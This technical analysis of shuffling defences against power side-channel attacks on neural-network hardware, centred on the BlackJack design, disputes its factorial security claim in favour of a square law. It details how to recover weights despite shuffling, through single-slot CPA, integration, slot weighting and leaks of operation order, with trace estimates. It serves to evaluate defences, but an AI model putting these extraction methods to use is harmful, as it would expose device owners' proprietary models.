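On a chip where a MAC takes seven cycles, both methods would increase running time by a much larger percentage. BlackJack would slow the keyword network by about 14%, and software shuffling would make it run more than eight times as long. If SHFL_GNI took three cycles, like the existing 32-bit instructions, BlackJack's slowdown would rise to about 43%. The ratio between the running times the two methods add depends much less on the length of a MAC. For the keyword network, software shuffling adds about 50 times as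 much running time as BlackJack with a one-cycle SHFL_GNI, and nearly 20 times as much as BlackJack with a three-cycle one.

For a battery-powered device, the energy used per run matters more than power or time alone. Multiplying the reported increases in power and running time gives about 4% more energy per run with BlackJack. If the slowdown is really 14%, the increase is about 18%. Software shuffling adds no circuits, but in the simulations it keeps the processor busy about twice as long on average, so each run uses about twice the energy.

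## How many more traces does shuffling force an attacker to collect?

According to Ganesan and colleagues, an attacker needs as many traces as there are possible orders. For one neuron with 64 weights, that is 64!, a number with 90 digits. At 1,000 traces a second, roughly the speed of their equipment, the attack would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years. Ganesan repeats the figure in a thesis and calls the extra time the cornerstone of the design's security.

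The usual theory of shuffling predicts a far smaller increase. Shuffling 64 weights should force the attacker to collect roughly 64², or 4,096, times as many traces, or only about 64 times as many with some simple processing. Collecting them on the same equipment would take minutes or seconds.

### Where the factorial comes from

The claim starts from the fact that CPA needs aligned traces. To collect traces in which all 64 weights fall in the same slots, an attacker would have to wait for the device to repeat an order by chance. Any particular order comes up on average once in 64! runs, and the attacker would not recognise the repeat.

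Guessing the orders is no easier, because the attacker would have to guess one for each of 100 traces, use the guesses to restore the original slot order, run CPA and check whether clear weights emerge. By this reasoning, 64! traces is an underestimate, because it allows only one trace per order and the unshuffled attack on the test network took 100.

Ganesan and colleagues calculate their published times by dividing the number of possible orders by 1,000 per second. The shortest time is seven days of recording, for 32 weights in two bins, which have 601,080,390 possible orders. (The thesis's table gives 191 years for this case because an exponent is missing its minus sign.) The figure of 4 × 10⁷⁸ years assumes a full permutation. BlackJack actually uses 16 bins, for which they calculate 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ years with 64 weights.

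CPA tests each weight separately, so the number of possible orders doesn't measure how hard the attack is. That count would suit a secret that an attacker can only test as a whole, such as a password. Ganesan and colleagues give separate testing as the reason larger unshuffled networks do not need more traces, and CPA still tests weights separately when the device shuffles. To recover weight 0 from the first slot, the attacker needs weight 0 to be there in some of the runs, whatever the order of the other 63 weights. Of the 64! orders, 63! begin with weight 0, which is one in 64.

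### The square law

Suppose the device draws full permutations of N weights, and the attacker gives every input a new random value in each run. The attacker looks only at the first slot and tests guesses for one target weight. In one run out of N, that slot holds the product for the target weight, and the power depends on the predicted Hamming weight. In all other runs, it holds a product of a different weight and input, which is unrelated to the prediction.

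These other runs push the numerator of the correlation up about as often as down, so on average they contribute nothing. The numerator therefore shrinks to 1/N of its former value. The denominator hardly changes, because the readings in the slot vary about as much as before. The result is

ρ(shuffled) = ρ / N

The attacker doesn't need to know which runs were useful. They can also tell which weight a high correlation belongs to, because the predictions for each weight use that weight's own input. The attacker can use one set of traces to test the same slot for weight 0 with the values of input 0, then for weight 1 with the values of input 1, and so on.

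To turn a correlation into a number of traces, researchers use a rule from Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*. DPA, or differential power analysis, is the family of statistical attacks that includes CPA. Mangard wanted chip designers to be able to estimate their products' resistance before building them, and the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* includes a rule of thumb for the same purpose. The formula is

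n = 3 + 8 × [z / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))]²

Here n is the number of traces, ρ is the correlation of the correct guess, and z depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. For 99.99% certainty, z is 3.72. When ρ is below about 0.2, the logarithm is almost exactly 2ρ, and the formula simplifies to

n ≈ 28 / ρ²

A correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 about 280,000. Dividing the correlation by N multiplies the number of traces required by N². Nagpal (2024) teaches the same quadratic growth in *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, and *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* uses it to estimate the strength of another shuffled design.

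Applying the square law to the results of Ganesan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many traces an attacker would need. Their attack on 16 unshuffled weights took 30 traces, so shuffling should raise the number to 30 × 16², or about 7,700. For 64 weights and a starting point of 100 traces, the number is 100 × 64², or about 410,000. At 1,000 traces a second, recording would take eight seconds in the first case and seven minutes in the second.

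The first of these estimates is probably too low, because the simplified formula does not hold for the unshuffled attack. The full formula gives a correlation of about 0.77 for an attack that succeeds with 30 traces. Dividing this by 16 gives 0.048, which requires about 12,000 traces. For 64 weights, the full formula gives about 475,000 traces. When the original signal is very clear, shuffling forces an attacker to collect somewhat more traces than the square law suggests, but the increase is nowhere near factorial.

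The derivation also assumes that the products themselves leak and that the inputs vary independently. If a chip leaked only the running sums, shuffling would be much more effective, because each sum depends on which products came before it. An attacker can make the inputs vary independently only in the first layer. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and tend to rise and fall together, so a product in the wrong run may not be pure noise.

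### Adding up the slots

Looking at a single slot wastes most of the data, because the target is somewhere in every trace. An attacker can use every trace by summing the power over all N slots and running CPA on the total, a method called integration or windowing. The total contains the target's contribution exactly once, whatever the order.

The numerator of the correlation is then as large as in the unshuffled attack. The total also contains N − 1 other products and the measurement noise of N slots, however. Independent variations add up as squares, so N slots together vary √N times as much as one. The correlation falls to

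ρ(integrated) = ρ / √N

and the number of traces rises by a factor of about N. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues give the same two results in their study of shuffled AES: a loss of t without integration and √t with it, for an operation spread over t points in time.

The table compares the estimates, assuming that the unshuffled attack on 250 weights takes 100 traces, as it did for Ganesan and colleagues' test network.

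| Weights | Traces without shuffling | One slot (N² times as many) | Sum of all slots (N times as many) | One trace per order (N!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 7,680 | 480 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 64 | 100 | 409,600 | 6,400 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ |
| 250 | 100 | 6,250,000 | 25,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁹² |

When using integration, the attacker should add up only the samples that leak, one or a few from each slot, because every other sample adds noise. Nagpal warns that finding all these samples may not be easy. It should not be very hard on a Cortex-M0+ with fixed-point numbers, since every MAC takes the same number of cycles and the slots are evenly spaced.

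An attacker can reduce the noise further by holding all other inputs constant. The other products then add the same amount to the total in every run, and only the measurement noise of the N slots remains. But each set of traces reveals only the weights attached to one input, whereas a single set recorded with random inputs can reveal the weights for all of them. Setting the other inputs to zero would help the attacker even more. Puškáč and colleagues mention that Brosch and colleagues added a protection against this because zeroing the inputs would make the attack significantly simpler. Ganesan and colleagues describe no such protection for BlackJack.

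Integration did not work as well on a real chip as in theory. When Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues tried it on an 8-bit microcontroller running shuffled AES, its success rate stayed very low for the numbers of traces they plotted, although it eventually succeeded with more. One reason was that their program kept the 16 bytes of data in different registers, which leaked slightly differently, and adding the slots together lost these differences. BlackJack's program uses the same instructions for every MAC, so its slots should leak more uniformly, but no one has published a test of this.

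An attacker with a practice device can do better than integration. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker first learns how likely each power reading is for each value the chip might be handling. For every guess, the attacker calculates how well the reading in each of the 16 slots fits, assuming that slot held the target. The attacker then averages the 16 results within each trace and multiplies the averages across all traces. Every slot counts equally, so the attacker doesn't guess the order here either.

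Reading the slots separately has the greatest advantage over summing them when there is little noise. Suppose an attacker can read exactly how many 1s are in each of 16 random 16-bit products. The attacker can reject a guess that predicts a product with three 1s if none of the readings is three. Fewer than 1% of 16-bit numbers have exactly three 1s, so a wrong guess that predicts such a product fails this check in about 87% of runs. Summing the slots would hide this evidence.

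In simulations by Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues, this attack clearly beat integration at low noise and roughly matched it at high noise. They conclude that shuffling can serve as a "noise amplifier" but never as a "noise generator". The Cortex-M0+ probably has little noise to amplify, since the unshuffled attacks needed so few traces.

### BlackJack's orders are not equally likely

Even if an attacker had to guess the order, the number of possible orders would overstate BlackJack's strength, because some orders are much more likely than others. Ten weights in two bins have 252 possible orders. While both bins still hold weights, each random bit halves the probability of an order. Once one bin is empty, the rest of the order is fixed, so orders that empty a bin early are more likely.

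| Slot in which the first bin runs out | Number of orders | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1/32 |
| 6 | 10 | 1/64 |
| 7 | 30 | 1/128 |
| 8 | 70 | 1/256 |
| 9 | 140 | 1/512 |

One of the two most likely orders is the unshuffled one, 0 to 9. It occurs whenever the first five random bits all select bin 0, because bin 1 must then supply the rest. With two bins, this happens in one run in 32. With 16 bins and hundreds of weights, it practically never happens.

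The difficulty of CPA depends more on how often a given weight falls in a given slot. With ten weights in two bins, the first slot can hold only weight 0 or weight 5, each with a probability of 1/2, so an attacker who tests weight 0 there needs about four times as many traces as without shuffling. With a full permutation, each of the ten weights would have a probability of 1/10, and the attacker would need about 100 times as many traces.

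With 16 bins, the first slot is equally likely to hold the first weight of any bin. Weight 0 is therefore there in one run out of 16, no matter how long the loop is. For a neuron with 250 weights, recovering weight 0 from the first slot takes about 256 times as many traces as without shuffling. A full permutation would raise this to 62,500 times.

Weights in the middle of a bin are better hidden because more random choices come before them. The eighth weight of a bin is most likely to fall in slot 113, but does so in only about one run in 104. Recovering it from that slot takes about 10,800 times as many traces as it would without shuffling, which is still only a sixth of what a full permutation would require.

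The attacker can also add up just the slots where a weight is most likely to be. If W slots contain the target with a total probability of q, the number of traces rises by a factor of

W / q²

The first 20 slots contain weight 0 in 72% of runs, so an attacker who adds them up needs about 38 times as many traces as without shuffling (20 / 0.72²). Adding up all 250 slots would require 250 times as many.

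The same kind of calculation applies to 32 weights in two bins, for which Ganesan and colleagues give a time of seven days. Every weight has at least one slot where it appears in about a tenth of runs or more. If the unshuffled attack takes 100 traces, about 10,000 should be enough to recover all 32 weights, and recording them would take ten seconds.

The shuffle has a further bias when a loop has fewer steps than there are bins. In a layer of ten neurons, six of the 16 bins are empty from the start, and the arbiter passes their share of the random numbers to the nearest open bins. If it always searches in the same direction, one neuron gets all six shares plus its own and comes first in 7 of 16 runs.

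### What shuffling the neurons adds

BlackJack also shuffles the order of the neurons in a layer. Ganesan and colleagues multiply the number of possible orders for one loop, M!, by the number for the other, N!. Under the square law, the attacker has to deal with M × N slots instead. In the first layer of the keyword network, which has 144 neurons and 250 inputs, a given product can fall in any of 36,000 slots.

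Fully permuting both loops would multiply the number of traces needed by about 1.3 billion for an attack on one slot, or by 36,000 for an attack with integration. If an attack needs 100 traces without shuffling, it would need 130 billion or 3.6 million with it. At seven cycles per MAC and the 24 MHz that Ganesan and colleagues assume, each run of the keyword network takes about 17 milliseconds, so the runs would take about 70 years for the first attack and 17 hours for the second. Shuffling both loops therefore protects well against an attacker who knows only ordinary CPA.

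The bins weaken the shuffling here too. The probability that the first slot of the layer holds the first weight of the first neuron is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256, instead of 1/36,000. For this weight, an attack on one slot would take about 6.6 million traces, or 31 hours of runs.

Shuffling the neurons also creates a problem for the attacker that these numbers leave out. Every neuron multiplies the same input by its own weight, so the input no longer identifies a single weight. An attacker who tests guesses for input 7 should find up to 144 correct values, one for each neuron, with nothing to indicate which neuron each belongs to. Similar weights produce similar predictions, so some of the 144 peaks will merge and others will combine the effects of several weights. The attacker probably needs well over 3.6 million traces.

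The attacker must then assemble neurons by picking one weight from each of the 250 sets. The original numbering of the neurons doesn't matter, because consistently renumbering a network's hidden neurons leaves its outputs unchanged, but a neuron assembled from the wrong weights is useless. The program finishes one neuron before it starts the next, so all the weights of a neuron fall in the same stretch of 250 slots. An attacker could therefore check whether two recovered weights tend to occur in the same stretch. This means combining two weak signals from each trace, which usually takes many more traces than detecting one.

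Ganesan and colleagues do not discuss this problem, although it is a better argument for shuffling the neurons than the factorial number of possible orders. The problem doesn't make the attack impossible, and an attacker who can read even part of the neuron order from the trace could avoid much of the work.

### BlackJack's own tests

Ganesan and colleagues tested shuffling on their practice board. Its chip has no shuffling circuit, so they calculated a new order for each run beforehand and loaded it onto the chip. The experiment therefore did not test the circuit meant to produce these orders.

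The experiment used 16 weights and varied the number of bins from one (no shuffling) to 16 (any order possible). It used 200 traces, twice as many as the earlier attack on the unshuffled network had needed. For each weight, the analysis compared the correlation of the correct value with the highest correlation of any value. Without shuffling, these correlations were the same after 30 traces, so the attack had found the weights. With shuffling, the correlation of the correct value stayed below that of the best wrong value.

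They also measured the partial guess entropy, which is the position of the correct value in the attacker's list of guesses, sorted by correlation. The best result for the attacker is 0. Without shuffling, the average reached 0 after 30 traces. With shuffling, it remained high and did not move towards 0. After about 150 traces it settled, at the lowest level for two bins and the highest for 16.

Ganesan and colleagues do not say how many guesses each list contained. All the averages fit on a graph that ends at 150. If the lists had 65,536 guesses, a position below 150 would mean that the attack had almost found the weight. The lists more likely had 256 guesses, which is the number an attack would produce if it recovered one byte at a time. In a list of that length, the correct value would be at position 128 on average if the attacker learned nothing.

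A third result concerns a network that recognises handwritten digits. The original classified 92.9% of images correctly, but a copy made from the weights the attack recovered under shuffling was correct on only 11.7%. Random guessing among ten digits would be correct about 10% of the time.

All of these results show that ordinary CPA fails if the attacker ignores the shuffling and collects only slightly more traces. They cannot show whether the number of traces needed grows with N! or with N², because the attack would fail in these experiments either way. Under the square law, the attacker would need at least 7,700 traces for 16 weights in 16 bins, and the experiment used 200. For the digit network, with 768 inputs and 128 neurons in its first layer, the attacker would need hundreds of billions.

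Ganesan and colleagues also tried 1,000 traces and saw no change. The 2023 paper reports this in a footnote. The thesis moves it into the main text and concludes that an attacker probably cannot defeat the defence just by collecting more traces. But 1,000 is only about 33 times the original 30, and under the square law an attacker would need at least 256 times as many.

With fewer bins, 1,000 traces should have been enough for some weights. The table's last column gives the estimated number of traces needed to recover weight 0 from the first slot, again starting from 30.

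| Bins | Possible orders of 16 weights | Runs with weight 0 in the first slot | Estimated traces for weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all | 30 |
| 2 | 12,870 | 1 in 2 | 120 |
| 4 | 63,063,000 | 1 in 4 | 480 |
| 8 | about 82 billion | 1 in 8 | 1,920 |
| 16 | about 21 trillion | 1 in 16 | 7,680 |

Mangard's full formula gives estimates up to about 60% higher, but those for two and four bins are still below 1,000. If the test orders followed BlackJack's rules, an attacker should have recovered weight 0 in both cases. Ganesan and colleagues report only averages over all 16 weights, in which one or two successes would hardly be visible. The results for individual weights could help settle the question.

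The same 1,000 traces could also have been used to test integration, which should need between about 500 and 750 traces for 16 weights. The paper does not report such a test.

### Tests of shuffled software

Other researchers have measured or estimated the effect of shuffling in software. Their results also apply to BlackJack, unless the attack exploits how the software generates the order.

Brosch and colleagues analysed the extra effort in theory and confirmed an increase with real measurements. Puškáč and colleagues report that Brosch's team estimated about 47 million traces for an attack on a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons. This is far fewer than factorial growth would require, since 15! alone is 1.3 trillion, but it is compatible with the square law. If the 15 neurons are the input layer, the first set of weights occupies 15 × 10 = 150 slots, and 150² × about 2,100 traces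 for an unshuffled attack gives 47 million.

At 1,000 traces a second, such an attack would take 13 hours, though Puškáč and colleagues call it impractical. If the attacker could integrate over all 150 slots, about 315,000 traces would be enough, which would take slightly more than five minutes to record. Brosch and colleagues' conclusion that shuffling makes attacks infeasible is more convincing for large layers and for attackers who do not integrate.

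In their own experiment, Puškáč and colleagues shuffled the seven products of each neuron on a Cortex-M4 but kept the neurons in order. Without shuffling, the attack recovered a weight from a few hundred traces. By the square law, shuffling should multiply that number by 7² = 49, giving about 15,000 traces if the starting point is 300, but the attack still failed with 50,000.

This is the best experimental evidence that shuffling can be stronger than the square law suggests, but several features of the experiment could explain the result. One is that the guesses were very similar, since Puškáč and colleagues tested 401 values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.01. Even without shuffling, the correct value was barely ahead of the best wrong one, so they had to recover the sign, exponent and parts of the mantissa separately.

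Mangard's formula compares the correct guess with one that has no correlation at all. To separate two nearly identical guesses, an attacker needs a number of traces roughly proportional to

(1 − ρ²) / ρ²

Puškáč and colleagues describe their unshuffled correlations as close to 1. If ρ was 0.9, this expression was 0.23 before shuffling. Dividing ρ by seven raises the expression to 59, which is about 250 times higher, instead of 49 times. An attack that needed 300 traces would then need about 76,000, more than they recorded. The small differences between similar guesses were visible only because the original signal was so clear, and after shuffling the other six products obscured them.

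Floating-point arithmetic also made the attack harder, because the later slots start at slightly different times in each run. For example, a target in the fifth slot does not always leak at the same sample. This timing variation cannot be the whole explanation, because the first slot always starts at the same time and contains the target in one run out of seven.

Noise is not the whole explanation either. A correlation of 0.9 divided by seven is 0.13, which should stand out clearly from chance correlations after 50,000 traces. Puškáč and colleagues found that the correlations had stabilised and that some wrong values remained well ahead of the correct ones. If noise were the cause, their lead should have shrunk as more traces were added.

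A likely cause is the wide search combined with the six inputs that Puškáč and colleagues held at 0.5. Without shuffling, they searched for the highest correlation within the first multiplication, but with shuffling they searched all seven. In the later slots, the chip is working with a running sum that usually already contains the target's product. Since the other inputs never change, the sum varies mostly with the target's input and can correlate strongly with the predictions. But adding other products changes which bits are 1, so the guess that fits the sum best is often wrong, and collecting more traces would not correct this.

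Repeating the test with six random values in place of 0.5 gave the same result. These values also stayed constant from run to run, so the running sum would have caused the same error.

The running sum could also explain why the attack recovered the sign of the weight despite the shuffling. Puškáč and colleagues suggest that it did so because most of the numbers in the neuron were positive. But numbers that stay the same in every run cannot track the changing input, whereas a running sum rises with the input when the weight is positive and falls when it is negative. Both of the weights they show results for, 1.43 and 0.99, are positive, so it is also possible that the attack tends to return a positive sign regardless of the weight.

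The attack did not use integration, which in theory should increase the number of traces needed only sevenfold, to about 2,000, although the uneven timing and running sums would make it less effective on this chip. A simpler improvement would be to vary all seven inputs and search only the first multiplication, where the running sum does not yet contain other products. The attack failed with 50,000 traces, but that number is not a safe limit, since Mikulec and colleagues used no more than that in their partly successful attack on a 784-input neuron.

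## What does a shuffled device still reveal?

The square law assumes the attacker knows nothing about the order of operations in a run. But a shuffled device uses power to process the order as well as the data. An attacker who can read even part of the order from a trace can concentrate on the slots where the target probably was, and so needs fewer traces.

### Weighting the slots

Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues modelled an attacker on shuffled AES who has two measurements in every slot. One depends on the data, as in ordinary CPA, and the other depends on the index of the item the chip is processing, and therefore on the order. The attacker can get the second measurement wherever the program uses that index, for example to fetch the matching part of the key or jump to the matching block of code.

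Without order readings, the attacker gives all 16 slots equal weight. With them, slot c gets the weight

w_c = p_c / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆)

where p_c is the probability of the order reading in slot c if the chip was handling the target there. The attacker then uses these weights to average the fit of each guess over the slots.

Suppose a device shuffles four items, numbered 0 to 3, and each order reading is the Hamming weight of the item's number plus noise about half as large as the effect of a single 1. In binary the items are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so their Hamming weights are 0, 1, 1 and 2. In one run the readings are 1.2, 0.9, 1.8 and 0.1, and the attacker wants to find item 3. An attacker who considers each reading separately would put 72% of the weight on the third slot.

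The attacker can do better by comparing the readings with whole orders, because each item occurs exactly once. A random start index allows only four orders, whose Hamming weights are 0112, 1120, 1201 and 2011. Only 1120 comes close to the readings.

| How the attacker uses the readings | Orders to compare | Weight on the third slot |
|---|---|---|
| Each slot separately | none | 72% |
| Whole orders, full permutation | 24 | 90% |
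| Whole orders, random start index | 4 | 99.6% |

Under a full permutation, the attacker can't distinguish items 1 and 2 by these readings, because both have a Hamming weight of 1. With a random start index, an attacker who knows the position of one item can work out the positions of all the others.

### Sixteen orders or 16!

If AES's 16 lookups are shuffled only by a random start index, an attacker has 16 orders to compare for each trace, which takes almost no time. With a full permutation there are 16! orders, or about 2⁴⁴, and comparing them all at a billion per second would take nearly six hours per trace.

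Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues tried two shortcuts for full permutations. The first was a beam search, which builds up orders slot by slot and keeps only the most likely ones. It was practical only while the noise was at most about half the effect of a single 1, because more noise made too many orders look plausible. The second was a correction to the weights that took little computation, based on the fact that the target can't be in two slots at once. Both gave only a small advantage over weighting each slot separately.

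In simulations, a random start index gave no protection until the noise exceeded the effect of a single 1. On a real 8-bit Atmel microcontroller, where the noise was about 1.8 times that effect, the version with a random start index was still as easy to attack as the unprotected one. The order leaked more strongly on the chip than in the simulations, which probably explains why the protection failed at a higher noise level. The attack used a practice device, so it represents a well-prepared attacker.

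A random start index should be even weaker for a neural network. A computer can still test every starting point of a 250-input neuron immediately, and each trace gives 250 readings of the operation order, all of which must match the correct starting point.

### Registers that reveal the order

The Atmel chip also leaked the order independently of the item numbers, through the same slight differences between its data registers that made integration less effective. A reading typical of one register suggested which byte the chip was processing, whatever the byte's value. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues call this indirect leakage.

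To use the register's effect on the readings, the attackers built separate templates for each of the 256 combinations of byte and slot. For every slot, they added up the probabilities of the reading over all 256 possible key values, which left only the effect of the register. This noticeably helped even the attack that ignored all direct readings of the shuffled order.

Indirect leakage matters for hardware shuffling because it doesn't depend on how the device generates the order. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues point out that their attack would apply even if the device prepared the order without leaking anything. They suggest randomising the registers as well as the order.

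These leaks also limit how much shuffling amplifies noise. Shuffling multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by a roughly constant factor when there is a lot of noise, but by a smaller factor when there is little, because the attacker can then read the order of operations clearly from the leaks.

### Where BlackJack's indices go

Ganesan and colleagues checked BlackJack's circuit with CocoAlma, a tool that searches a Verilog description for differences in timing or power that could leak information. The tool accounts for glitches (brief unintended changes in a signal) and found no leaks.

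The result is hard to interpret because the check depends on which values the user marks as secret, and Ganesan and colleagues do not specify them. BlackJack never handles weights or inputs, so it can't leak them directly, but it could leak the shuffled order. It holds each index in an ordinary register until the processor reads it, and the power used to update that register should depend on how many bits change. Its 16 counters are also physically separate registers, and small manufacturing and layout differences could distinguish them, as they did the registers on the Atmel chip. A Verilog description does not include these differences.

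The check also covers only BlackJack, and the processor then uses every index that BlackJack supplies. In a fully connected layer, the input's address depends on the input index, and the weight's address depends on both the input index and the neuron index. The sum's address depends on the neuron index, although the compiler may keep the sum in a register. In the convolutional code in Ganesan's thesis, a 3 × 3 filter would give an attacker nine opportunities to read each column index, because the index helps determine nine input addresses, one after another.

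This argument is inferred from the published code, and no one has measured how strongly the addresses leak. The trace experiments with precomputed orders do not measure this, because their analysis tested guesses for the weights and did not try to recover the order.

Suppose such a leak let the attacker read the exact number of 1s in each input index of a 250-input neuron. At most 70 indices share the same number of 1s, so the attacker would have to add up at most 70 slots instead of 250 to be sure of including the target. By a rough estimate, integration would then need at most 70 times as many traces as an attack on an unshuffled device.

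The bins would help the attacker further, because someone who has correctly followed a run up to a certain slot knows that the next index is one of at most 16 candidates, one from each open bin. Wrong guesses would often show up later, because they would require a bin to supply more indices than it contains. There are still far too many possible orders to list, so the attacker would need a method like beam search, with the same sensitivity to noise.

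The order of the neurons may be easier to recover. Each neuron loads all of its weights once, so the total number of 1s in their addresses is the same in every run, however BlackJack shuffles the inputs. In the first layer of the keyword network, if the weights start at an address whose low bits are all 0, the totals for the first three neurons are 983, 1,233 and 1,241, not counting the fixed part of the address.

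If the noise in each slot is 2.5 times the effect of a single 1, the total noise over 250 slots is about 40 times that effect. Assuming that a 1 in an address uses as much power as a 1 in the data, an attacker could distinguish the first neuron from the second with a single trace, but not the second from the third. Variation in the data would blur the totals somewhat, but the gap of 250 should remain visible. Even a rough grouping of the neurons would make it much easier to work out which recovered weights belong together.

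### Attacks that do not need the order

An attacker can also look for a quantity that stays the same whatever order the operations run in. Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023) did this in *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber* to break a protected encryption program on a Cortex-M4. Saber is a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. The program combined shuffling with masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. Ngo and colleagues added shuffling to an existing masked version because no version with both protections was available.

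The program decrypts a message of 256 bits and processes the bits in a random order. The attack works as follows:

1. A neural network examines each of the 256 slots and decides whether the bit there is 0 or 1. It does not need to know which bit of the message it is.
2. The attacker counts the 1s, which gives the same total in every order.
3. The attacker alters the encrypted message so that one chosen bit flips, and counts again. If the count rises, the bit was 0. If it falls, the bit was 1.
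4. The attacker repeats the third step for all 256 bits.

This takes 257 measurements. Ngo and colleagues repeated each one ten times to reduce errors, so they needed 2,570 traces to recover the key for one session. Recovering the long-term secret key took 24 specially constructed messages, or 61,680 traces, recorded in about 3.2 hours. In ten tests, an average of 1.2 of the key's coefficients remained uncertain, and a computer found the right values in a fraction of a second.

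The count has to be almost exactly right, so the neural network must be very accurate. If it reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, the count is right only 28% of the time, compared with 88% if it reads each bit correctly 99.9% of the time. Ngo and colleagues took four fifths of the training data from a practice device with shuffling switched off. The rest came from the target itself, using messages of all 0s or all 1s, for which the order makes no difference.

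An earlier attack on the masked program without shuffling needed 24 traces, so shuffling 256 bits multiplied the number by 2,570, including the tenfold repetition. The number of possible orders, 256!, has 507 digits, so this is practical evidence that the number of orders does not determine the number of traces. The result does not transfer directly to neural networks, because a bit has only two possible values and the attacker can't flip a secret weight. The closest equivalent is to change one input and observe the total power over all slots, which is how integration works. The attack did not exploit the way the program generated the order, so generating it in hardware would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

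Shuffling can leave the total running time unchanged too. Ganesan and colleagues argue that BlackJack also stops a timing attack on floating-point networks, which exploits the way some processors slow down when a result is extremely small. In their example, a multiplication on an x86 processor takes 124 cycles instead of 10 if the product falls below the normal range of 32-bit numbers. The attacker reduces an input x until the slowdown begins. At that point the product is about 2⁻¹²⁶, so the size of the weight is about 2⁻¹²⁶ / x.

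Shuffling moves the slow multiplication to a random slot, but the neuron as a whole still takes 114 cycles longer. An attacker who changes only one input therefore knows which input caused the delay. Shuffling the neurons would hide which neuron the weight belongs to, but not the weight's size. This makes the claim that BlackJack prevents this attack doubtful, although the attack does not affect the fixed-point networks that Ganesan and colleagues used to test the design.

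### What statistical tests detect

A leakage test checks whether power use depends on the data at all, without trying to recover a weight. Mikulec and colleagues ran such tests on their shuffled 784-input neuron before attacking it. They recorded two groups of 25,000 traces that differed only in the value of the first input. In some tests this value was fixed in both groups, and in others it was random in one group.

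The standard method, TVLA, uses Welch's t-test to compare the average power of the two groups at each sample. A result above 4.5 counts as a leak. Mikulec and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of the readings, including their spread and extreme values. They set its threshold at 11.18 to give both tests the same false-alarm rate of 6.8 in a million per sample.

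The Anderson–Darling test consistently exceeded its threshold in all four settings from about 20,000 traces per group onward, while the t-test generally stayed close to its threshold. In one setting shown in detail, the Anderson–Darling test found three leaking samples and the t-test found none.

Three samples are only modest evidence of a leak. Each test covered 108,300 samples, so it would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average if nothing leaked. If the samples were independent, a test would produce three or more false alarms about 4% of the time. The agreement between the four settings makes a real leak more likely.

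Recovering the weight's exponent provides better evidence. Mikulec and colleagues took the two most prominent samples from each test, multiplied their power readings in each trace and ran CPA on the product. The attack succeeded within 50,000 traces with the samples from the Anderson–Darling test, but not with those from the t-test.

Mikulec and colleagues recovered the weight's 8-bit exponent, but they had only 14 candidates to choose from because they assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested values in steps of 0.0001. The correct exponent reveals only that the weight's magnitude is between 0.0625 and 0.125. They did not report recovering its sign or remaining digits.

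The positions of the two samples, 85 and 108,106, suggest how the attack could work with so few traces. The first is at the very beginning and the second is near the very end. Each multiplication takes about 138 samples, so the later sample falls during the last multiplication or just after it. By then, the running sum contains the target's product in practically every run, whatever the order. If the attack exploits leakage from the final sum, the square law for a single slot does not apply. Running the attack on the later sample alone would test this explanation. BlackJack would not remove such a leak, because the final sum is the same however the device generates the order.

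### The network's architecture

Shuffling does not hide how many operations a network performs. Puškáč and colleagues compared traces of the same small network with and without shuffling. The five neurons of the first hidden layer and the seven multiplications in each neuron were clearly visible in both. They conclude that an attacker can still recover the architecture by looking at the trace, and note that their method was not meant to prevent this.

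The same should be true of BlackJack, because the program still finishes one neuron before starting the next and ends each neuron with its activation function. An attacker can count the neurons and their inputs and measure how long the activation function takes, as on an unshuffled device. BlackJack therefore addresses only part of Ganesan's threat model, in which the attacker also wants the architecture.

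Shuffling interferes with the CPA step that Batina and colleagues used to find the boundaries between layers. But an attacker can often find these boundaries without CPA, because the number of inputs per neuron changes from one layer to the next. In the keyword network, the attacker can find the end of the first layer this way but not the end of the second, because neurons in the second and third layers have the same number of inputs.

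BlackJack's own instructions may reveal where each layer starts and what type it is. Filling the banks before each layer takes 64 load instructions for a fully connected layer, 96 for max pooling and 128 for a convolutional layer. An attacker would have to recognise these instructions in a power trace, and no one has tested whether this is possible on a real chip.

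## How do other shuffling designs and masking compare?

Ganesan and colleagues tested BlackJack's orders with at most 1,000 traces, on a chip without a shuffling circuit. Two newer processors, ShuffleV and PermuteV, were built on FPGAs and attacked with up to a million traces. Both extend Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core with a two-stage pipeline. Unlike Arm's instruction set, RISC-V is free for anyone to use.

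### Reordering a program's instructions

Shuffling circuits for ordinary processors are older than attacks on neural networks. *An Architecture-Independent Instruction Shuffler to Protect against Side-Channel Attacks* (Bayrak, Velickovic and Ienne, 2012) describes a circuit that sits between the processor and its instruction memory and randomises the order of independent instructions. The circuit added about 2% to area and 1.5% to power, did not slow the program, and made a power attack on AES over 360 times as hard. The square law gives a similar factor, 256, for shuffling AES's 16 lookups.

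This method relies on the programmer or a special compiler to mark which blocks of instructions can be reordered. In *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025), the processor itself finds instructions it can reorder, so it can run existing programs unchanged. ShuffleV holds the next few instructions in a buffer, four in the most-tested version. In each clock cycle, it randomly picks one that does not need the result of another waiting instruction, runs it and refills the buffer. If the random number points to an instruction that is not ready, ShuffleV takes the nearest one that is.

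Programs often reuse the same register for unrelated values, which would make some instructions wait unnecessarily. ShuffleV avoids this by giving each new result its own physical register, a technique borrowed from faster processors. Most of the slowdown comes from pauses in loops. Each pass through a loop ends with a branch instruction that determines whether the loop repeats. In the simplest version, the processor cannot fetch more instructions until it has run the branch, and then it has to refill the buffer.

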